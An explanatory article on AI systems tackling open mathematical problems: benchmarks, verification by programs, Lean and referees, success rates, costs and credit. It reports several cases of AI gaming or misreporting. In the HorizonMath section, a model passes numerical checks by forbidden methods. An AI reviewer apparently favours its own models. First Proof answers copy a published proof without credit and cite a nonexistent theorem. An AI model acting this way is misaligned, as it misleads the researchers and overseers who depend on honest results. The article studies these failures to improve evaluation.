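# Open mathematical problems as tests of AI understanding, and why AI results are easier to judge in retrospect

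## What is an open problem, and why test AI on one?

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question with no known answer in the literature. Since 2025, AI systems have solved many of them, including some of the most famous, and several research groups now use collections of open problems to test what AI can do. It is less clear what we can learn about a system from its solution, or how much the solution matters to mathematics. Mathematicians often settle those questions long after the solution is announced.

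### Basic terms

The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, a typical open problem, asks how many colours it takes to paint every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. As of August 2026, mathematicians knew only that the answer is 5, 6 or 7 (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect to be true but have not proved, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A proof derives a statement by logical steps from what is already established. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by showing that multiplying any finite list of primes together and adding 1 gives a number with a prime factor missing from the list. A counterexample is a single case that shows a general claim is false. An even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes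 would disprove Goldbach's conjecture, which would solve the problem just as a proof would.

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. For example, Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains a formal proof of Euclid's theorem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems in the same way. GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, is an early example.

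### Why tests with known answers lost their value

For years the standard mathematical benchmarks used questions with known answers. When GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, were released, language models scored below 10% on both. Both tests now do little to separate the best models from one another, according to *Soohak* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that this still didn't show whether AI could do research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.

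High scores were also hard to trust because of contamination, which occurs when a solution, or most of one, is in the material a model was trained on or can look up. Old exam questions circulate online with their solutions, and a model that has met a solution can reproduce it, so its score then measures memory. *MathArena* (2025) looked for this effect by comparing models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would suggest, often by 10% to 20%. *MathArena* also found eight of the 2025 problems online in a similar form, so the newer exam was not entirely free of contamination either.

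The known answer to a problem can also be wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote for it. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

One way to avoid contamination is to use problems whose answers are unpublished. For the First Proof challenge of February 2026, mathematicians supplied ten questions from their own research that they had solved but whose answers they had not published, and AI models solved more than half of them. The models could not have memorised the answers, but the mathematicians already knew them, so solving the questions added little to mathematics.

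### What open problems offer instead

Solving an open problem adds to mathematical knowledge. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gives this as the main reason for using such problems, because they show whether AI can advance a research field. He treats protection against leaked answers as a secondary advantage.

Adamczewski and Bloom observe that an open problem stops a model from memorising the exact result, but that even a famously difficult one may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed. A correct solution is therefore weaker evidence than *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) suggests. The paper introduced HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, and argued that because unknown solutions exist in no training corpus, any correct one "would therefore signal genuine reasoning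 ability and autonomous discovery". Adamczewski and Bloom follow Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, in treating contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model repeats a whole solution from the literature. Towards the other, it recombines known results in a way that would pass as legitimate research if a person had done it.

A problem listed as open may also have been solved already, because lists mark a problem as open when their keepers know of no solution. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that one well-known database listed as open. The team solved four problems and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

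An open problem also becomes less useful as a test once someone publishes a solution, because later models can learn it or look it up. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* therefore sets out a policy of retiring each problem once it is solved. Other researchers solved two of the problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), a benchmark of open research questions, while the paper was still in preparation.

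The more obvious difficulty with testing AI on an open problem is that examiners have no known solution to compare its answer with. Benchmark designers get around this either by choosing problems whose solutions a program can check or by requiring formal proofs.

### Where the problems come from

Much of the evidence about AI and open problems comes from two collections. Epoch AI released the first version of FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with 14 problems and had expanded it to 50 by 31 July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three reviews them: Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. Contributors to the pilot guessed that the mathematician best placed to solve a given problem would need between one week and ten years of full-time work to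 have an even chance, though Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* adds that many of them thought such guesses might be no better than noise. Each problem must have its own verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions, which considerably limits the problems that can be included. Romik gives the example that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have fitted the format but a proof would not. Epoch also rates each problem's importance in advance, which it calls notability.

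The other collection is Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. Bloom started the site in 2023, mainly for his own use. By September 2026 it held 1,217 problems, of which 652 remained unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Some have shaped whole subfields, while others attracted almost no attention until Bloom listed them, so a count of "Erdős problems solved by AI" doesn't distinguish between the two. Bloom therefore picked out 68 open problems that he considered significant and difficult, and Epoch turned them into a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős.

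### Chronology, October 2025 to November 2026

- **October 2025.** Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing Bloom's site, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, when he tried problem 339 on ChatGPT and got back a reference to an existing solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then recovered lost solutions to nine more problems, Scientific American reported.
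- **25 December 2025.** Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two enthusiasts in their early twenties, announced an autonomous AI solution to Erdős problem 333. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in 1977.
- **4 January 2026.** Barreto and Price obtained a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. Nobody found an earlier one, and Tao described the AI's work as more or less autonomous.
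- **March 2026.** An AI system solved a problem from Epoch's collection for the first time, a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, as reported in Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.
- **Spring 2026.** Price used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, by a strategy that surprised specialists, according to Nature.
- **20 May 2026.** OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946.
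- **19 July 2026.** The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5.
- **1 August 2026.** OpenAI published ten more results in mathematics and theoretical computer science.
- **12 August 2026.** Epoch provisionally marked a problem about Hadamard matrices, special square grids of 1s and −1s, as solved by AI, Epoch AI's changelog records.
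- **8 September 2026.** OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).
- **6 October 2026.** OpenAI released hundreds of papers, covering 372 open problems by the count of Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*.
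- **20 November 2026.** Alpöge, by now at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that encodes how the primes are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes.

### Judging a result in retrospect

In early December, djbinder (2026) called frontier AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Given the year's results, that is a reasonable description of what the systems produce. It doesn't explain what the solutions are worth or what produced them, and two members of Epoch's editorial board expect those answers to come slowly.

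In the board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Litt writes that the problems asking for an improvement on an existing record, like many others in the collection, "can only really be evaluated in retrospect". A new record could come from a new idea or from an old idea with far more computing power, and nobody can tell which until there is a solution to read. Bloom wants to know whether a solution's methods go on to solve other problems, and whether they change how mathematicians understand an area or are just a set of tricks that serve a single purpose. He writes that the true importance of a solution "may take years or decades to become evident", and that the same holds for human research.

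The two delays have different causes. Experts can start answering Litt's question the day a solution appears, if they can follow it, but Bloom's depends partly on mathematics that nobody has done yet, so even experts who understood the solution perfectly could not settle it yet.

It therefore helps to judge separately whether a result is correct, new, important, and evidence of understanding. Computers can now often check correctness quickly. Judging novelty, meaning how far a solution goes beyond known results and techniques, takes a literature search and then an expert's judgement. Even a correct AI proof for problem 333 would not have provided a new answer, because Erdős had already solved the problem in 1977. The answer to problem 728 does appear to have been new, but Tao noted that people had already proved similar results by similar methods.

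A result can be correct and new but still matter very little. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and were solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The unit distance conjecture, by contrast, had been the subject of numerous papers. A result's importance is how much it matters to the rest of mathematics. A problem's fame is only a rough guide to this, because the answer to a famous question may not lead to any further mathematics.

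Understanding is the hardest of the four to establish, partly because the word has two meanings here. It can mean whatever grasp of the mathematics the AI itself has, as shown by what it can do, or it can mean what people gain when they learn from a result why it is true and what else follows. A system might solve a problem with little insight of its own. When Epoch AI launched the collection, it warned of one such case, in which an AI proposes an efficient search and a company runs it for a month on a supercomputer. People can also be certain that a theorem holds without knowing why. On 21 November, a day after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified all 17 million lines of it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same statement, they looked forward to the work that would explain the proof's new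 ideas.

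## How is an answer checked when nobody knows it?

There are three ways to check an answer to an open problem. A program can test the object the AI produced, a proof assistant such as Lean can check a formal proof, or experts can referee a written one. A pass means something different in each case, and no single method works for every problem.

### Testing an object with a program

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Splitting a very large number into its prime factors can be practically impossible, but anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying them together. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) call this property the generator-verifier gap in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, the latest version of the HorizonMath paper. HorizonMath and Epoch AI's collection of open problems both depend on it.

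A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The grid with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) is a Hadamard matrix of order 2, where the order is the number of rows. A program can check two rows by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Each agreement adds 1 and each disagreement adds −1, so the sum is zero exactly when the rows agree in half of their positions. In matrix notation, a grid H of order n is a Hadamard matrix if HHᵀ = nI, where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped and I has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

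Above order 2, Hadamard matrices can exist only at multiples of 4, and mathematicians conjecture that one exists at every multiple of 4. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest order in doubt was 668 for about twenty years.

A grid of order 668 has 668 × 667 / 2 = 222,778 pairs of rows. Comparing them all takes about 149 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. But finding a suitable grid by trial and error is hopeless, because each of its 668² = 446,224 entries has two possible values. That makes 2^446,224 candidates, a number more than 134,000 digits long.

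On 12 August 2026 Alpöge posted a Hadamard matrix of order 668 on X, and others for the eleven remaining orders below 2,000 that were still in doubt. The post contained the signs and a short program to assemble them, but no explanation of how the team had found the matrices. The mathematician Ion Nechita checked the claim on a phone while queueing for eclipse glasses, using about twenty lines of Python from an AI (Nechita 2026, *New Hadamard matrices*).

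Egan and colleagues confirmed all twelve matrices and then analysed their structure. The one of order 668 is made of square blocks, each 166 entries wide, inside a border 4 entries wide. Four rows of 166 signs determine all the blocks, so this layout leaves only 664 signs to choose, but their 2^664 combinations are still far too many to try. At five of the other orders, unusual regularities in the signs suggest how the team narrowed its search, but the matrix of order 668 has none. That matrix is certainly correct, but we can't tell from it whether the solution came from a new idea or from an old one with more computing power, which was Litt's question.

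Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI the same day. The announcement credited three people as well as Claude, and Epoch said it would revise the label if later reports showed that people had contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas. Epoch's verifier tests only the matrix, so it could not show who contributed those ideas.

### When a pass is only evidence

The check is exact for a Hadamard matrix, for HorizonMath's other constructions, and for its problems that ask for an improvement on a published record. But many of its problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate, and the check for these is weaker.

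One of these numbers is an integral from a calculation in physics, with a value of about 1.77425. A computer can work it out to as many digits as anyone wants, but the paper it came from gave no formula. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. HorizonMath's program evaluates such a formula and accepts it if it matches the reference value to 20 digits, or to fewer if the reference itself is less precise. This one matched to 140.

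A match does not prove a formula, because two different numbers can share a long run of digits. For example, e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of 262,537,412,640,768,744 and agrees with it to 20 significant figures, but it is not a whole number. Wang and colleagues therefore regard a formula that passes as a strong conjecture until someone proves it. For the integral above, they also give a derivation, so the evidence for that formula is not only numerical.

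A model can also get a match by cheating, for instance by writing the decimal value into its answer. HorizonMath's prompts therefore give at most five significant figures of the target, and a language model screens each answer for forbidden methods. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol produced 50 answers that matched numerically but broke the rules. The screening model can make mistakes, such as rejecting an unusual but legitimate formula.

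Epoch AI also accepts numerical evidence for some of its problems. Some require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check every case. Epoch instead asks for an algorithm and runs it on selected numbers for which nobody knows a construction and which are too large for a search to succeed. An algorithm that passes probably works in general, but it could still fail on an untested number.

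Writing a reliable verifier can be difficult. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on variants of the problems with known solutions, yet on 31 July 2026 it withdrew two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for an algorithm to decide whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that passing one strand through another just once can turn the knot into a plain loop. The other asked for surfaces with many singularities, or points where a surface is not smooth. A month earlier, Epoch AI had noted that the verifier for the surfaces problem could not yet handle one method of solution. An AI using that method could have solved the problem and still failed the test.

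The opposite error is to accept an answer that misses the point. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* shows how easily this can happen in a worked example with five staircase-shaped paths and the polynomial 1 + 2q + q² + q³. The task is to find a natural rule that gives each path a number, so that one path gets 0, two get 1, one gets 2 and one gets 3, matching the coefficients. Counting the whole squares between each path and the diagonal works, and the same rule works for larger sets of paths. But assigning the numbers arbitrarily in those proportions would also pass the numerical check, and it would explain nothing. In the benchmark, an answer that passes this check therefore goes to a language model, which judges whether the rule is natural, and then to an expert, who has the final say. Even a formal proof that a rule always gives the right polynomial would not be enough, because the goal is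 an explanation.

### Checking a formal proof

A proof in Lean starts from a formal statement of the theorem. A person or an AI then writes the steps, often using commands that fill in routine reasoning. Lean expands these into a completely explicit derivation, and a part of the program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's three standard axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. The check doesn't depend on how long the proof is, who wrote it or whether anyone understands it.

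A file may compile in Lean without errors and still not contain a proof. Lean lets people leave a placeholder for an unfinished step or add their own axioms, and a submission might also redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, to guard against this. It compares the submitted statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, rejects placeholders and extra axioms, and runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. Users then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in.

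None of this shows that the formal statement matches what its author meant. The AI system in *Maestro* (2026) exposed a simple mistake of this kind in a problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. The problem concerns an infinite sum f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …, in which every coefficient is 0 or 1. Given that f(2/3) = 3/2, contestants must prove that f(1/2) is irrational. The formal version had "f 1/2", which in Lean means f(1) divided by 2, instead of "f (1/2)". At x = 1 the sum grows without limit, and Lean by convention gives such a sum the value 0. The formal statement therefore amounted to the claim that 0 is irrational. The system's disproof of it was valid but had no bearing on the competition problem.

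In research problems too, a formal proof can settle a different statement from the one intended. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built an AI system, described in *h1*, that found a short disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous statement about which shapes are spheres, because the formal version had left out a hypothesis. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a test on 100 conjectures, counted two formally proved results as failures because each proved only a weaker statement than the one intended.

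*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements, led by Google DeepMind. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics. An audit of 100 statements found 14 mismatches. Seven changed the problem slightly without making it easier, four made it impossible to prove, and three made it weaker. A misstatement can therefore prevent an AI from solving a problem, as well as make the problem easier. The collection's maintainers inspect every claimed solution to an open problem by hand.

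Sometimes the original problem is itself faulty. Repeated attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978, a question about the values of polynomials, showed that the original wording had left out several necessary conditions, and this led to a corrected version.

Writing the formal statement before anyone has a solution prevents people from adjusting it to fit the proof. *Formal Conjectures* contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem before AI systems resolved both in 2026, and formal proofs of both results used those statements.

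Formalising a written proof can also expose mistakes in it. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a paper that several AI systems reviewed before GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to formalise it. Within a day, the formalisation revealed gaps that all the reviews had missed, and the model then repaired them. But in the first Lean version, two parts of the main theorem relied on assumptions that were not in the paper. Lean's kernel does not check whether assumptions match the paper, so these were found only when the Lean version was compared with the manuscript. Further work removed them.

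### Refereeing a written proof

Mathematicians usually write their proofs in ordinary prose, and other experts read them. A referee can judge whether a proof answers the question its author meant to ask, and can comment on its novelty, clarity and treatment of earlier work. If the proof has a flaw, a referee can ask for a repair, whereas a proof-checking program would only reject it.

Checking these answers takes a lot of work. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round of First Proof, thirty referees reviewed 39 AI submissions to ten problems, with two or three referees per submission. That comes to at least 78 reviews, and the organisers would have to repeat the process for every new system. In Epoch AI's editorial commentary, Litt describes a flood of AI-generated mathematics, much of which nobody has yet checked for correctness, let alone for interesting ideas.

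AI reviewers are cheaper, but they often disagree. In *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), seven AI models attempted 82 open problems in mathematics and physics, and four models reviewed every submission. The four reviewers judged 15, 13, 9 and 9 of GPT-6 Astra's 82 submissions to be solutions.

The highest of these counts came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It credited both OpenAI models in the test, including itself, with more solutions than any other reviewer did, and each of the other five models with fewer. This could reflect a bias towards its own style of argument or a stricter reading of weaker submissions. The counts alone are not enough to tell which, but either way, a solve rate based on AI reviewers depends partly on the choice of reviewer.

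An important result is worth checking with both experts and Lean. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had proved a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, two specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, had examined the paper at short notice, and Claude had also produced a formal proof. The specialists could judge whether the paper proved what it set out to prove, while Lean could catch a faulty step they missed.

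### Which problems each method favours

Checking answers by program favours constructions and counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis is that infinitely many zeros all lie on one line. A single zero off the line would disprove it, and a program could check that zero, so Romik says a disproof would fit Epoch AI's format. A proof has to cover every zero, so there is no single object to test. Epoch AI still left out the disproof, because most mathematicians believed no counterexample existed. A collection of this kind could therefore never have recorded the proof of November 2026.

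Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems call for a general proof, so verifiers can test only a small part of mathematics. The problems that Epoch AI did find lean towards combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI warns that AI may be unusually good at these problems, in which case success on them would be weaker evidence of its ability in the rest of mathematics.

A verifier also can't confirm that a problem has no solution. If no Hadamard matrix of order 668 had existed, an AI could have searched forever without finding anything the verifier would accept, and even a correct proof that none existed would have failed. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. The object may not exist, or it may be too large for the program to check. Epoch later removed another problem because it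 was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. A long run of failures on a problem is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks the ability to solve it.

Formal proofs avoid much of this. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath Erdős and OEIS Open let an AI prove either a conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair test. A conjecture could in principle be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, but this exception is much narrower than the one Epoch faces.

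Checking answers in Lean favours subjects that its library covers well. More than half of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* come from number theory and combinatorics. An AI might also find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, perhaps because the argument relies on standard theorems that the library still lacks. Bloom writes in Epoch AI's commentary that in many areas formalising an argument is much harder than finding one that seems to work. He sees this as a reason to keep benchmarks like Epoch's, which test mathematical ability separately from skill with Lean.

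Referees can check proofs in any subject, but only if the proofs are short and clear enough to read. First Proof's organisers chose questions they knew had short proofs. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, has 17 million lines and would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

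## How often does AI succeed, and how much of the work is its own?

Companies and individual users announce the problems their AI solves and seldom mention the ones it fails on. A company that announces ten solutions may have tried twelve problems or twelve thousand, so outsiders cannot work out the success rate.

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) lists this reporting bias among several defects in the public evidence. Announcements also tend to leave out how many attempts and how much computing a solution took, how much people guided the AI, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems, so an announcement can't show whether one model is better than another or when AI first became able to solve the problem.

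Even a published success rate needs careful reading. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a Google DeepMind project that ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in one formal collection. The agent resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. But the collection included variants and parts of problems as separate statements, and the agent unambiguously solved only four problems.

A controlled test avoids most of these defects by choosing the problems in advance, giving every model the same budget, allowing no human intervention during the run and reporting every result. Contamination depends on the choice of problems, so the tests below use open or unpublished ones.

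### FrontierMath Erdős

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom looked for open problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. An AI gets one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It must prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. It can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but not the internet.

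Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

One of the two, problem 126, is about how many primes divide at least one of the sums you get by adding every pair in a set of n different whole numbers. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a better lower bound. GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. When n is a million, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000.

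The other, problem 74, is about colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part came extremely close to needing only two. GPT-6 Astra showed that three colours are enough if the finite parts come close enough.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, a rate of 2.9%. If we treat the conjectures as a random sample of similar problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.4% to 10%. For a model that solved none, it runs from 0% to about 5%. The intervals overlap, so the main run alone is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four models.

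Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Counting the main run as well, it solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

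GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its two successes in the main run were not luck. That makes a real gap between it and the other models more likely. Its results on problems 548 and 571 show that the model can fail once on a problem it is able to solve. But repetition didn't help on most of the remaining conjectures, as 172 completed attempts at 56 of them produced no solutions.

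Erdős posed Problem 1 of the collection in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. He conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

### What a solution costs

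The cost of a solution depends on whether we count the failures. The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost $1,586 in total, and an announcement could truthfully give that figure. But all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

In the main run, 68 attempts at $300 each cost $20,400 and produced two solutions, so Adamczewski and Bloom estimate a cost of about $10,000 per solution. The average over all attempts is higher, partly because Epoch AI retried unsolved problems with larger budgets and paid to solve some problems again. Both averages are based on very few solutions. At $300 an attempt, the confidence interval for the success rate implies a cost per solution from about $3,000 to more than $80,000.

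The $10,000 estimate also assumes that each attempt stopped at $300, but the failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the test software calculated costs at a cheaper model's rates. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. At the true prices, the whole run cost about $37,000 for three solutions, or about $12,000 each.

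The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because every solution has to be formal. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's written disproof was 18 pages, but a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite.

The scores also go out of date quickly. When Epoch AI published them on 1 September 2026, OpenAI had already spent four days training an internal model that *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

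### Why there is no lasting percentage

Future models may learn the published solutions to these problems during training. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but changes every model's score. GPT-6 Astra scores 0 out of 63 when the five problems it solved are left out. A later model that solved three of those 63 would score 5%. Comparing this with GPT-6 Astra's original 3% would badly underestimate the improvement, because the later model would have solved only problems that GPT-6 Astra could not.

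Epoch AI's other collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has the same difficulty. Solved problems stay on its list, labeled with who solved them, but they are no longer a fair test of models that may have learned the solutions. Epoch has also added problems and withdrawn others, which changes the total. A record of which problems AI has solved, when, and with which model is more informative than a percentage.

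Such a record still leaves out failed AI attempts. Epoch AI stopped displaying them on the collection's website in June 2026, although it continues to report notable partial progress.

### OEIS Open: less famous conjectures

AI does much better on open problems that have attracted less attention. OEIS Open contains 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on sequences of whole numbers. Google DeepMind researchers asked Gemini to pick 500 interesting but not famous conjectures from a list of 2,649, and eight were later excluded for technical reasons.

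Adamczewski reports that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, or 30%, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Google DeepMind's own, much more elaborate system had resolved 9% with a slightly older model. Adamczewski also tested models on a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, and they resolved between 29% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 44% (Claude Fable 5).

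GPT-5.6 Sol came within a percentage point of Claude Fable 5 on that subset, yet both models scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, even with a larger budget. Both tests use open conjectures and require Lean proofs, so the large difference in scores comes mainly from the choice of problems. We therefore learn little from the claim that AI can solve open problems unless we know which problems were tested.

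Nearly half of the OEIS conjectures concern sequences whose entries list no links or references, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. Some of the conjectures may also be misstated in Lean. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's solutions with a second program, the total fell from 147 to 144 because a few of the formal statements were defective.

Each tenfold increase in the budget raised scores by only about ten percentage points. Neither access to the mathematical literature nor a more sophisticated agent affected them.

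Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost an average of $10 each. But it failed on 345 conjectures, and if each of those attempts used its full $50, the cost per solution was closer to $130.

### First Proof: solved but unpublished problems

Mathematicians had already solved all of First Proof's unpublished questions, so the contributors can say how hard each answer was to find.

The first batch of ten questions, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. The organisers published the questions, let anyone work on them for a week and then released their own solutions. They didn't grade the AI answers or verify that the AI had worked alone, so the reports of success had some of the defects that Tao describes.

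For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four AI systems themselves on ten new questions (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and the editors then rated each answer as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without a further check.

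Seven of the ten questions received a passing answer from at least one system, where passing meant earning one of the top two ratings. ProofCouncil, built by a team from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University with Liam Price, did best, passing on six questions, although a technical fault stopped it from answering one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, whose team included Tao, each passed on five. A system from Princeton, which suffered technical faults, passed on one. Overall, 17 of the 39 answers passed.

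The most elaborate systems also cost the most. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a single prompt for each question and cost $117 in total, or about $23 per pass. ProofCouncil relied mainly on the same model but cost $3,186, or about $530 per pass.

The time people had needed to solve a question was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had worked on their question about lattices for a total of four or five months, and two systems solved it flawlessly. Larry Guth had needed about two weeks of part-time work for a question in geometry, and all four systems failed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its answer to Guth's question on a theorem that was essentially what it had to prove, but the paper it cited contains no such theorem.

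Using unpublished questions reduced contamination but did not eliminate it. Richard Schwartz had already published a proof of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, and he contributed a variant of that conjecture as a question. Three systems answered correctly by adapting his published proof, in places line by line, and none properly credited it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that referees would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human submission. The answers still passed because the grades depended mainly on whether the mathematics was correct.

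Seven out of ten is also not an estimate of how much research AI can do. The organisers asked for questions with proofs of at most eight pages. They also tried the questions beforehand on several weaker models, which solved none of the ten in the final set.

On OpenProblemBench, the test graded by AI reviewers, Li and colleagues let seven models work offline for up to 12 hours on each problem. GPT-6 Astra had an average solve rate of 14%, and no other model averaged more than about 7%. The four reviewers disagreed about how many problems GPT-6 Astra had solved, but all ranked it first, so its lead is more convincing than the exact figure.

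### When people and AI share the work

These tests exclude human help, but many of the best-known results came from people and AI working together. Epoch AI has changed how it labels such results. At first it marked a problem in its open collection as solved by AI only if the AI had worked entirely on its own. It marked all other solved problems as solved by humans.

A problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃ showed how awkward it can be to separate AI's work from that of people. Each polynomial with rational coefficients has a group that describes the symmetries among its roots. Mathematicians wanted a polynomial whose group is M₂₃, a collection of about ten million ways to rearrange 23 objects. A team of mathematicians solved the problem with AI's help, and on 11 August 2026 Epoch AI marked it as solved by humans.

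Epoch AI required that the core ideas came unambiguously from AI, and relied heavily on the authors to say whether they had. One author said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear" and that drawing a sharp line would probably be impossible. Another described some of the most important decisions as "clearly mathematical judgments made by the human collaborators".

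The next day, Epoch AI provisionally gave the AI label to the Hadamard matrix of order 668, although the team that found it had not yet explained how. Relying on authors' accounts has a weakness, because a team can lose the AI label by describing its collaboration frankly or keep it, at least for a time, by saying very little.

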